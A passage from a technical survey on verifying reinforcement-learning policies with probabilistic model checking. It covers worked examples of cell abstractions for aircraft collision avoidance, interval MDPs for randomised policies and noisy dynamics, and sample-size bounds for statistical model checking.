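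Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the computation needed for extraction grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Their method, RNN-ProVe, instead examines the network itself. It fixes one observation, such as an obstacle straight ahead, and estimates how much of the hidden-state space would make the network choose a bad action. Many hidden states could never arise in a real run, so a classifier trained on hidden states from the policy's own runs filters them out. The estimate has a stated error and confidence level.

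This avoids the gap between network and controller, but it checks individual steps and gives no failure probability for a whole run. It also measures a volume of hidden states, where rare states can count as much as common ones. A network that chooses badly in 5% of that volume could therefore make the mistake in far more, or far fewer, than 5% of its encounters with the obstacle.

### Several agents in one chain

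When agents take turns, a team of policies can be treated as a single policy. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, Gross (2025) adds a variable called turn to the PRISM model to record whose move it is. A program uses this variable to pass the state to that agent's network, then returns the network's action. COOL-MC then builds the chain as it would for one agent. Gross takes each network's most probable action, so the caveat about sampling applies here too.

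The whole MDP for a model of a Pokémon battle was too large for memory, and building the chain for a full battle was still unfinished after 24 hours, so Gross checked the endgame instead. With 20 hit points and one healing potion left, the chain has 6,720 states, compared with more than 31 million in the MDP, and the first agent uses its potion with probability 0.65. In another game, three agents collect coins on a 4×4 grid, and two of them collide with probability 0.36.

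Gross also tested how many agents the method can handle, using a game in which each agent repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky option. Checking the whole MDP worked for up to 23 agents, when it had about 100 million states. The chain method handled more than 100, but the chain for 100 agents has only 100 states. The first agent never chooses the risky option and the chain barely branches, so Storm has little to check. The time to query the networks grew steeply with the number of agents, and a less predictable team would produce a much larger chain.

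When agents move at the same time, the sum runs over all their joint actions. If they choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual action probabilities. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions in every state.

A team's risk also needs a careful definition. Marzari and Marchesini count a team as unsafe if any agent misbehaves, but their measure uses only the worst agent's figure. If two agents each misbehave with probability 0.1, the measure is 0.1, but the chance that at least one misbehaves can be as high as 0.2. A query on the joint chain avoids this problem because the chain models all the agents together.

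The chain describes the team only as long as every policy in it stays fixed. If a person replaces one agent, or a developer retrains one, the computed probability no longer applies. Leaving that agent's choices open turns the chain back into an MDP, which gives only a range of probabilities. If an unknown agent made the choice in state 0 of the four-state example, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.68.

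## Covering continuous states with finitely many cells

The exact method needs a list of states, and no such list exists when the state contains a real number such as a position or a speed. The difficulty comes mainly from the starting states. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that runs from one known state can reach only finitely many states if the horizon is fixed and each action has finitely many outcomes. The exact method would still work for that one start, but developers need an answer for every possible starting state, and there are infinitely many.

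Researchers divide the state space into finitely many regions, called cells, and treat each cell as one state of a finite model. A cell might contain all altitudes between 600 and 610 feet combined with all climb rates between 10 and 11 feet per second. Cells include the states between the points of a grid, where the network may choose a different action than it does at the points themselves. States in the same cell can behave differently, so the model cannot give an exact probability of failure. Resolving every uncertainty in favour of failure gives an upper limit on that probability for every state in the cell. A finite model that gives such a limit is called an abstraction.

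### From a verdict to a probability

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-developed application. ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of approaching aircraft, stores its advice in very large tables. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents an open-source imitation called VerticalCAS, whose table covers 36.4 million states. Neural networks trained to copy the table take up 103 kilobytes instead of 1.22 gigabytes. They give the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time, and the mismatches are a good reason to check the networks themselves.

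Julian and Kochenderfer divided the state space into 653,600 cells and gave each one to a neural-network verifier, a program that proves what a network can output over a whole region of inputs. The verifier determined which of nine pieces of advice, such as "do not climb", the networks might give somewhere in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. They then traced which cells the aircraft could move to, second by second. They proved that the aircraft never come dangerously close if the pilot's acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value, but the proof failed when they allowed a difference of 6.

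Their method answers only yes or no, so one improbable sequence of unlucky accelerations is enough to make the answer no. They could obtain a proof only by assuming a narrower range of accelerations than in the model they had used to derive the table. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, kept the cells and the verifier but computed a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

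### The calculation

Katz and colleagues explain their method with a slippery square world. An agent has to reach a goal in the upper right corner without falling into a pit in the centre. It can choose to move up, down, left or right. It moves one unit in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and one unit in each of the other directions with probability 0.1. The agent's position is continuous, and the network maps each position to one action.

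The calculation has four steps:

1. The verifier finds the set A(c) of all actions that the network could take somewhere in cell c. The cell in the bottom left corner, for example, contains points where the network moves right and others where it moves up.
2. For each action a and each random outcome i, which has probability p_i, the program calculates the region where a run could land from any point of c. C_i is the set of cells that this region touches.
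3. Every cell that overlaps the pit gets the value 1, and all other cells start at 0.
4. The program updates the other cells repeatedly, until the values settle.

The update in step 4 uses two equations. The value x(c) of a cell is

x(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′|c,a) · x(c′),

where the sum covers all cells c′. The transition probability T is

T(c′|c,a) = Σ p_i, summed over the outcomes i for which c′ has the highest value in C_i.

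The equation for x(c) has the same form as the one for a Markov chain, except that it uses the most dangerous action the network might choose. The equation for T assigns each outcome's whole probability to the most dangerous cell it could reach, even if nearly all of the landing region lies elsewhere. Since the most dangerous cell depends on the current values, T can change from one round to the next.

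Suppose the verifier finds that the network may go up or right in some cell. An upward step could land in a cell with value 0 or 0.02, a downward step in one with 0.03 or 0.13, a left step in one with 0.12 or 0.13, and a right step only in cells with value 0. If the network goes up, the bound is 0.7 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.13 + 0.1 · 0.13 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.04. If it goes right, the bound is 0.7 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.13 + 0.1 · 0.13 = 0.028. The cell gets the larger value, 0.04.

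The result is never lower than the true probability of falling into the pit. With no steps left, this holds because any point in the pit lies in a cell with value 1. Suppose the bound holds with k − 1 steps left. From any point in a cell c with k steps left, the network takes some action in A(c), and each outcome lands in one of the cells in C_i. For each outcome, the calculation uses the highest value among those cells, so the bound also holds with k steps left.

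This argument depends on the verifier, because the bound may be too low if the verifier wrongly excludes an action. Verifiers can easily be conservative by keeping any action they cannot exclude.

### Two sources of excess

The bound can be much higher than the true probability for two reasons. The first, which Katz and colleagues call policy over-approximation, occurs when a cell contains a boundary between two actions. The calculation then assumes the worse action everywhere in the cell, even if the network takes it in only a tiny part. The second is worst-case transition error, which comes from assigning each outcome's whole probability to a single cell.

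Both can occur in the four-state example if its states stand for cells of a continuous system. A policy that always picks a0 in state 0 fails with probability 0.14. If the verifier cannot exclude a1 there, the bound on this probability rises to 0.68. If the verifier establishes that the policy picks only a0, but the landing region of the outcome leading to the goal also touches the failure cell, the bound is 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.44.

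Transition error grows with the number of steps, as if an opponent could move the aircraft to the worst point of its current cell once a second. With cells 50 feet high, the error could reach 2,000 feet over 40 seconds, enough to turn a harmless encounter into a collision in the model. Julian and Kochenderfer had this problem with a version of their system that gives turning advice. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, accumulated error let the modeled intruder get closer than a real one could, and they were unable to prove safety.

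### Splitting cells where it matters

Smaller cells reduce both errors, but making every cell small takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues therefore split cells selectively, before and during solving.

Before solving the model, the program starts with one cell that covers the whole state space. If the verifier finds more than one possible action in a cell, the program splits it and checks the parts, until each cell has a single action or reaches a minimum size. Large areas where the network always gives the same action remain whole, and small cells gather along the boundaries between actions. To save many calls to the verifier, the program first queries the network at the corners of a cell. If two corners give different actions, it splits the cell at once, only along the dimensions in which the corners disagree. On the full aircraft problem, this method took 656 seconds, against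 an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

These splits address only the uncertainty about the action. During solving, the program also measures the gap between the highest and lowest values within each C_i. In the slippery-world calculation above, the widest gap is 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10, for the downward step. The program splits the cell if the gap exceeds a threshold or if the possible actions in the cell lead to very different values. The new cells therefore appear where the danger changes quickly from place to place.

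### The aircraft experiment

Katz and colleagues tested the method on a new set of VerticalCAS networks. A state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the number of seconds until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and the previous advice. There are nine networks, one for each possible value of the previous advice, and each has five hidden layers of 25 units. A failure is a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when the countdown reaches zero.

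The randomness comes from the accelerations. Each second, the intruder accelerates upward at an eighth of the acceleration of gravity, downward at the same rate, or not at all, with equal probability. The aircraft that receives the advice responds one second late, and after any advice to manoeuvre it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

They first fixed the intruder's descent rate at 90 feet per second, where the excess was especially large. The bounds below are the highest across all encounters that start 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

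| Splitting | Threshold | Cells | Solving time (s) | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before solving only | none | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also by gap between landing cells | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Also by gap between landing cells | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Also by gap between landing cells | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Also by gap between actions | 0.005 for both | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

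The networks and the aircraft model are the same in every row, so the bound's entire fall from 1.0 to 0.0268 is a reduction in excess. Nearly all of the fall came from reducing transition error. Splitting by the gap between actions quadrupled the solving time and lowered the bound by less than 0.004, probably because the splits before solving had already removed most of that error. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells.

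For the full problem, in which the intruder can have any vertical speed, the calculation took about 10 days on nine processor cores. The highest bound was 0.0605, for an encounter in which both aircraft descend fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. Katz and colleagues compared the bounds with results from 1,000 simulated encounters at each of various starting points, and from a model check of the original table. In the cases they plotted, the bounds were never below either set of results and stayed close to both, which suggests they were only slightly too high there.

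The 6% chance of a near-collision is the highest among all starting cells, not a risk per flight. Every encounter in the model starts with the aircraft on course to lose horizontal separation, and the pilot often does the opposite of what the system advises. A regulator would need to know how often such encounters happen and how pilots really respond, which the calculation does not show. The calculation was useful for debugging, because early runs exposed an error in the way the team had generated the networks.

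### When the chosen action fails

In the aircraft model, the randomness is in how the aircraft move. Bacci and Parker instead developed their method, MOSAIC, for fully predictable environments where the hardware sometimes fails to carry out the policy's action correctly. A fault model lists the possible failures and the probability of each. For example, an action might fail to execute, or it might "stick" and execute twice.

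MOSAIC does not start from a grid. Its regions are boxes, which consist of one interval for each state variable, and the program creates them as it goes:

1. It starts with boxes that cover all the initial states.
2. It splits each box into parts in which the policy always takes the same action. To test for an action, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly when the network chooses that action, then calculates an upper and a lower limit on this output over the box. If both limits are negative, the policy always takes the action there, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise the program halves the box and tries again.
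3. For each part and each possible fault, it calculates a new box that contains every state the system could reach.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the new boxes up to the horizon, and stops early at any box that touches a failure state.

The boxes become the states of an MDP. Each choice in a box stands for a part of the box, not an action of the agent, because the real state could lie in any part. Suppose the policy for balancing a pole pushes left in one half of a box and right in the other, and an action sticks with probability 0.2. The box then has two choices, one for each half, and each choice leads to one new box with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2.

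The model checker PRISM then calculates the highest failure probability over all ways of making these choices. One way is to always pick the part that contains the real state, which reproduces the real system's behaviour or something worse, so the maximum cannot be lower than the true failure probability. Bacci and Parker prove this by the same kind of induction over the number of steps as above.

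They trained networks with three layers of 64 units on two standard control tasks, with a 0.2 probability that an action sticks. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, described by its angle and speed, and balancing a pole on a moving cart, described by four variables. The program handled horizons of up to 7 steps. The MDP had up to about 160,000 states for the pendulum and 75,000 for the cart, and the calculations took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

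The output is a map of bounds over the starting states. A user who accepts a 1% failure probability, for example, can read off the starting regions where the bound is below 1%. If too few regions qualify, the program splits the others and recalculates the part of the MDP reachable from them. After 50 refinements, the pendulum's MDP had grown to about 225,000 states, and more starting regions had a bound of exactly zero. From those regions, the pendulum cannot fail within 7 steps, whichever actions stick.

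Seven steps is a very short horizon. Bacci and Parker trained the policies in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and if their cart task kept the standard step of 0.02 seconds, the guarantee covers about a seventh of a second. The aircraft calculation covers 40 steps, and its runs share the same fixed cells, whereas MOSAIC keeps creating new boxes. A box that encloses all the possible next states usually also contains some impossible ones, which produce further boxes in the next step.

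### What a high bound means

An upper bound can show that a policy is safe enough, but not that it is unsafe. If the limit on collision probability is 5%, a bound of 0.0268 shows that the policy meets it, while a bound of 1.0 gives no information. The first and last rows of the aircraft table describe the same networks, so someone who read the first row as evidence of danger would have rejected a system whose risk was at most 2.7%.

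Evidence that a policy is unsafe has to come from elsewhere, such as simulated runs that end in failure or a lower bound on the failure probability. A calculation on the same cells would give a lower bound if it used the least dangerous action and landing cell each time and gave the value 1 only to cells entirely within the failure region. If the lower and upper bounds were 0.02 and 0.03, the user would know that smaller cells could hardly change the answer, while bounds of 0 and 1 would be useless. Neither team calculated lower bounds, though Bacci and Parker planned to use them to measure precision.

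### Limits on size

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals for each variable, four variables need 100 million cells and ten need 10²⁰. According to *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025), researchers agree that abstractions often have to be infeasibly large to be accurate enough. Selective splitting postpones this growth, but in the worst case it ends with a uniform grid. Katz and colleagues say that their method will not scale to inputs such as camera images. Supermartingale certificates don't need a finite model, but verifying them is also difficult.

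The size and type of network matter too, because the verifier has to analyse the network instead of just querying it. In 2021, verifiers worked best on small networks with simple architectures, but this limitation has since eased. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place. This verifier also supports recurrent networks and transformers. But a competition entry may spend minutes on one query, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's turning-advice system needed 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 hours of processor time, or about 55 microseconds each. Queries on a larger network would take far longer.

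Both methods also require that the policy picks one action in each state and that random events have finitely many outcomes. Wind, for example, can push an aircraft by any amount within a range, so the aircraft could end up in many cells, and the probability of reaching each one depends on where in its cell the aircraft started. A policy that randomises causes a similar problem, which *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles by giving each transition a range of probabilities.

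## Interval MDPs for randomised policies and noisy dynamics

Two states in the same cell can give a randomised policy different action probabilities. A network might brake with probability 0.80 at one edge of a cell and 0.97 at the other. The method used for the aircraft networks would assume that the policy always takes the worse action in that cell. In the four-state example, for a policy that picks a0 at least 80% of the time, the method would give a bound of 0.68 on the failure probability, the value for always picking a1, although the policy fails with probability at most 0.248. Averaging the action probabilities over the cell would be unsafe, because the average is too favourable for some states. The usual solution is to record the lowest and highest probability for each transition and use the worst combination.

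### The model and the two sides that resolve it

An interval MDP has finitely many states and one or more choices in each. For each state, choice and next state, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability. For a given state and choice, any transition probabilities that lie within the limits and add up to 1 are admissible, so the lower limits must total at most 1 and the upper limits at least 1. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every lower limit equals its upper limit.

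An interval MDP becomes a Markov chain when its policy selects a choice in each state and a second function, usually called the adversary, selects admissible probabilities for that choice. If the question is how likely a trained policy is to fail at worst, both the interval MDP's policy and the adversary maximise the failure probability. If engineers are designing a controller, the choices are real actions, and the controller and the adversary have opposite aims. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) therefore defines an optimal robust policy as one that maximises the probability of meeting the requirement under the worst-case adversary.

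### One step of robust value iteration

Suppose state 0 of the four-state example stands for a cell in which the policy picks a0 with probability between 0.8 and 1, and so a1 with probability between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the probability of moving to state 1 is 0.8 · 0.7 + 0 · 0.4 = 0.56, and the upper bound is 1 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.78. The same calculation gives [0.24, 0.30] for the goal and [0, 0.12] for failure.

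Robust value iteration updates the states' values round by round, like the calculation for a Markov chain, but first finds the worst admissible probabilities. State 1 already has the value 0.2, the failure state 1 and the goal 0. The update for state 0 then takes four steps:

1. Sort the next states by value, highest first: failure, state 1, goal.
2. Give each its lower limit: 0, 0.56 and 0.24. This uses up 0.80 of the probability.
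3. Hand out the remaining 0.20 from the top of the list. Failure takes 0.12, which is all it can take, and state 1 takes the other 0.08.
4. Add up the values, weighted by these probabilities: 0.12 · 1 + 0.64 · 0.2 + 0.24 · 0 = 0.248.

For the best case, the program distributes the remainder starting from the bottom of the list. The goal gets 0.06 of it and state 1 gets 0.14, which gives 0.70 · 0.2 = 0.14. If a state has several choices, the program repeats the calculation for each one and keeps the highest result for the worst case or the lowest for the best case. It must sort the list again in every round because the values change.

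Here both limits are exact, since a policy that picks a0 80% of the time fails with probability 0.248 and one that always picks it fails with probability 0.14. The bounds are looser for other properties, such as the probability that a run ends without passing through state 1. The adversary can assign probability 0.30 to the goal and 0.12 to failure, 0.42 in total. But 0.30 requires a policy that always picks a0, and 0.12 requires one that picks it 80% of the time. No single policy does both, and the true maximum is 0.36. The bound is loose because the intervals limit each transition probability separately and don't capture how the probabilities depend on each other.

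### Bounding a neural policy that randomises

In 2022 Bacci and Parker used interval MDPs to check randomised policies in continuous environments. Their environments are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. As in their 2020 method, the program builds regions step by step from the initial states and splits them into parts, which become the choices of the model. The new step bounds the probability of each action in each part. If two actions lead to the same region, the program adds their bounds.

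The regions are template polyhedra, shapes with flat faces whose directions the user fixes in advance. They are rectangles if all the faces are parallel to the axes, and octagons if diagonal faces are added. Bacci and Parker also tried directions chosen to follow the boundaries between the policy's decisions. Position and speed tend to change together, so the states can form a slanting strip, and a rectangle around that strip also contains corners that the system never visits.

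Finding the action probabilities takes two stages. The network's last layer produces one number x_i for each action i, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities:

p_j = exp(x_j) / Σ exp(x_i), summed over all actions i.

The program first finds the lowest value l_i and the highest value u_i of each output within the region by solving mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit of the network either passes on its input or outputs 0, and a variable that is 0 or 1 records which. The rest of the network is linear. A policy with k actions requires solving 2k of these optimisation problems per region.

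The second stage combines the outputs. Dividing the formula by exp(x_j) gives p_j = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(x_i − x_j)), where the sum now covers only the other actions. The probability of action j therefore rises with its own output and falls when any other output rises. Its upper limit combines the highest output for j with the lowest for all others:

exp(u_j) / (exp(u_j) + Σ exp(l_i)), with i ranging over the other actions.

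The lower limit swaps the roles of l and u. If one action's output lies between 1 and 2 and the only other action's output lies between −1 and 0, the first action has a probability between 0.73 and 0.95. The paper's formula has 1 − l_i where l_i belongs, which would give an upper limit of 0.5 in this example. This looks like a misprint. Bacci and Parker published their code, so readers can check whether it has the same error.

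Even the correct limits can be too wide, because the highest output for one action and the lowest for another may occur at different points of the region. The method therefore splits a region until the upper and lower limits for every action differ by less than a chosen threshold. To save time, it first queries the network at 1,000 random points in the region. If any action's probabilities at those points differ by more than the threshold, it splits the region without solving any optimisation problems.

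The program also uses the sampled points to choose where to split. For each available direction, it sorts the points along that direction and tries every cut, labelling points on one side 1 and on the other side 0. It computes the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the labels match the policy's probabilities, and uses the cut with the lowest value. Suppose four points in a row have braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A cut in the middle has a cross-entropy of 0.16, and a cut after the first point 0.51, so the program cuts in the middle. A minimum width prevents it from creating regions too thin to be useful.

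Bacci and Parker prove that the highest failure probability in the interval MDP is never below the true one. The induction for the 2020 method also proves this if the adversary uses the network's action probabilities in the real state, which lie within the limits. The proof in their appendix instead sets every transition to its upper limit. No adversary could choose these limits in the four-state example, where they add up to 1.20, but the result still holds because the induction uses only the true probabilities.

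### What the bounds came to

Bacci and Parker trained policies for three tasks with PPO, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car must not hit the car ahead, which drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The third is the pendulum, now with three actions. They allowed three hours per check, and the horizons are roughly the longest that could be checked in that time. The program can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it, which saves time but makes the model coarser.

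| Task and horizon | Threshold | Shape | Bound with merging (minutes) | Bound without merging (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | 0.1 | Rectangles | 0.63 (30) | 0.006 (91) |
| Ball, 20 steps | 0.1 | Octagons | 0 (33) | 0 (111) |
| Car, 7 steps | 0.5 | Rectangles | 0.62 (29) | 0.17 (64) |
| Car, 7 steps | 0.5 | Octagons | 0.12 (30) | 0.12 (52) |
| Car, 7 steps | 0.5 | Chosen directions | 0.53 (34) | 0.16 (48) |
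| Car, 7 steps | 0.33 | Rectangles | 0.084 (85) | 0.040 (176) |
| Car, 7 steps | 0.33 | Octagons | 0.078 (60) | 0.031 (152) |
| Car, 7 steps | 0.33 | Chosen directions | 0.47 (70) | 0.038 (113) |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | 0.5 | Rectangles | 0.057 (71) | 0.057 (69) |

For the same car policy, the bounds range from 0.031 to 0.62. Octagons always did at least as well as rectangles. The chosen directions did not help, and Bacci and Parker suspect that they group large areas of states that eventually overlap with the unsafe region. Building the model took most of the time.

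The bound of 0 for the ball is less impressive than it looks. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a true failure probability of 0 would mean that no sequence of actions can make the ball stop within 20 steps, and every policy would pass. Otherwise, the program rounded some very small probabilities down to 0.

For the car, the seven-step horizon is too short to include a crash that no policy could prevent. The initial states include a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 32 metres per second, 4 more than the car ahead. The policy can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, so it needs four seconds to match speeds, and the gap would shrink by 8 metres in that time.

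### Systems with continuous noise

Continuous noise, such as wind, also requires intervals. Building an interval MDP then means finding the smallest and largest probabilities of moving from one cell to another, over all starting points in the first cell.

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, calculate them for systems whose next state is the output of a neural network plus Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. The network stands for the dynamics and can include a neural controller. The calculation has three steps:

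1. Rescale the variables so that the noise is independent in each and has a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find two linear functions that lie below and above the network's output everywhere in the starting cell. Because they are linear, checking the cell's corners is enough to find a box that contains every possible output, which is the centre of the noise.
3. For each target cell, find the point of the box nearest to the target's middle and the point farthest from it. The nearest gives the upper limit on the probability and the farthest the lower limit. Each is a product of one bell-curve probability per variable.

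Suppose there is one variable, the network's output lies between 0 and 0.5, and the target cell runs from 1 to 2. The output nearest the target, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.242 of landing in it, and the farthest, 0, gives 0.136. If the starting cell is cut in half so that the outputs run from 0 to 0.25 in one half and from 0.25 to 0.5 in the other, the interval narrows to [0.136, 0.187] for the first half and [0.187, 0.242] for the second.

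Adams and colleagues compute both lower and upper bounds on the probability of meeting a requirement, so they can sort starting cells into those that meet it with probability at least 0.95, those that do not, and those still undecided. They score each cell by multiplying the gap between its two bounds by the total width of the intervals on its incoming transitions, then split the cells with the highest scores. For a three-variable model of a car overtaking an obstacle, this took 36 minutes and produced about 10,000 states, a fifth as many as a uniform grid would have needed. A five-variable system, with networks of five layers of 100 units, took about two hours and produced 15,000 states, equivalent to fewer than seven intervals per variable on a uniform grid.

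In these experiments the program chooses between several controllers. Checking one trained policy is the simpler case with a single choice per cell.

### How many variables the method can handle

Memory is the main obstacle, because an interval MDP stores a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability for every pair of states and every action. A seven-variable system with eight intervals per variable has about 2.1 million states, and its limits would fill 70 terabytes.

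Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, avoid this when the noise in each variable is independent. They store a separate list of intervals for each variable, so the seven-variable system needs about 56 intervals per state instead of 2.1 million. The update finds the worst case for one variable at a time. Separate lists also make the bounds tighter. Suppose two variables can each take two values, and one joint outcome has probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4. Independence fixes the probabilities of the other three outcomes at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, but an ordinary interval MDP might also allow 0.3, 0.22 and 0.08.

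Mathiesen and colleagues tested the method on 12 processor cores, mostly with a horizon of 10 steps. The table gives the lower bound on the probability of success, averaged over starting cells, and the average gap between the lower and upper bounds.

| System | Variables | States | Time (s) | Lower limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, model learned from data | 3 | 25,600 | 33 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
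| Building climate, linear | 4 | 1,225 | 0.3 | 0.263 | 0.734 |
| Pole on a cart, neural model | 4 | 192,000 | 787 | 0.004 | 0.763 |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 369 | 0.958 | 0.042 |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 13,970 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

The new method took 13 minutes on the pole and cart, compared with almost 12 hours for the 2022 method. But its average lower limit was 0.004 with a gap of 0.76, so the result shows almost nothing about whether the pole stays up. The slower method's gap was about as wide. The seven-variable result, which took just under four hours, is for a linear system with no neural network and no actions to choose from. Eight intervals per variable were enough for that system, which suggests that it is easy to keep safe. For neural systems, it is more realistic to say that these experiments reached four or five variables.

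SySCoRe, an older tool, keeps a single probability for each transition instead of an interval and separately tracks the error that cells introduce. On a two-variable parking task with 2,500 cells and 100 steps, its average error was 0.265, against 0.020 for the interval method. However, it used far less memory. With 360,000 cells, SySCoRe reached an error of 0.006 using 115 megabytes, whereas the interval method needed 938 megabytes to reach 0.007. Mathiesen and colleagues expect the interval method to do better with more variables, because it needs fewer cells along each one, but SySCoRe's grids allow at most two variables, so the experiment could not test this.

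Few of the systems in this line of work contain a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes one. A policy trained for 5,000 episodes drives a car out of a valley, and a second network estimates the car's position from a camera image with Gaussian noise. Even for this small task, the finite models in PRISM were so large that the paper lists scalability as the most obvious limitation.

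### Other kinds of noise

The nearest-and-farthest-point calculation works because the noise follows a bell curve and adds to the next state. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) handles noise with any known distribution, including noise that interacts with the dynamics. The method divides the range of the noise into pieces and calculates, for each piece, the region where the next state could land. The lower limit on the probability of moving to a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose region lies entirely inside the cell, and the upper limit is the total for the pieces whose region touches it.

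This can lose a great deal of information. In their example, the noise has five pieces with probability 1/5 each, and no landing region fits inside a single cell, so every lower limit is 0. One piece always lands in cell 5 or cell 6, so the probability of landing in one of these two cells is at least 1/5. The interval MDP still allows both cells to have probability 0, which is impossible in the real system.

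Gracia and Lahijanian propose two remedies. One adds limits on the total probability of groups of cells, such as at least 1/5 for cells 5 and 6 together. The other moves to a group of cells with a fixed probability and lets the adversary choose the cell within the group. They prove that the second is at least as tight as the first for the same cells and pieces of noise, and it takes less computation to solve. The second closely resembles the rule that Katz and colleagues used for the aircraft.

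Lower limits of 0 on transition probabilities weaken the results most when a query has no step limit. Suppose a robot leaves a room at each step with a probability in [0, 0.1]. In the worst case it never leaves, but if the interval is [0.001, 0.1], it is certain to leave eventually. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for linear systems with enough sampled runs, every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above 0. The corresponding construction for nonlinear systems with unknown dynamics does not guarantee this.

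If the noise distribution is unknown, samples can be used instead. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) counts how many noise samples lead from a cell into a target and converts the count into limits on the transition probability with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard formula for the probabilities compatible with an observed count. If none of 1,000 samples touches the target, the upper limit is about 0.005 at a confidence level of 99%. That confidence covers only one transition, and a model may have a million. Being 99% sure that all the limits are right requires a much higher confidence level for each transition, which raises the upper limit to about 0.019. The resulting bound on the probability of failure holds only with the stated confidence, whereas it would be certain if the noise distribution were known.

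## Statistical model checking: estimating the probability from simulated runs

Interval methods can handle neural systems with only four or five variables because they have to cover every state that might occur. Statistical model checking avoids this by simulating the policy in the environment model many times. The share of runs that fail estimates the failure probability, and a formula bounds the estimate's likely error.

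This works because a fixed policy leaves no choices open in the model, so every run from the same starting state is an independent draw from the same distribution. In the four-state example, each run of the policy that picks a0 fails with probability 0.14. Each run also gives one independent sample in models with billions of states or real-valued variables. Zarei, Wang and Pajic, in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the method for physical systems with neural controllers, where exhaustive search does not scale.

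### What the method needs

The program needs a simulator that samples the next state given the current state and an action. It stores only the current state, so its memory use does not grow with the model. Randomised policies and policies with memory are no harder to simulate, because the program just samples the action or carries the hidden state from step to step. Randomising a policy can greatly enlarge the Markov chain used for exact model checking, but it does not increase the number of simulation runs needed.

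The user has to connect the policy to the tool. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tools pick among the available actions at random if they have no policy. In the four-state example, such a tool would report about 0.41, the average of 0.14 and 0.68.

The program must also decide from a finite run whether the run meets the requirement. For a step-bounded query, it stops after k steps. Without a step limit, a run that has not failed yet might still fail later, unless it has entered a state that it cannot leave, such as the goal in the example. In some models, a run can also circulate forever among a group of safe states. To recognise such a group, the program must remember the states it has visited, so its memory use may grow with the size of the model. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues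 (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, therefore assume that every run eventually enters a state that it cannot leave, which is true of most verification models.

### How many runs

Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the share of failures among n runs. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the estimate is too high by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²), a result that Hoeffding later generalised. The same limit holds for estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

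n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

| Error | Confidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 |
| 0.01 | 99.9999% | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

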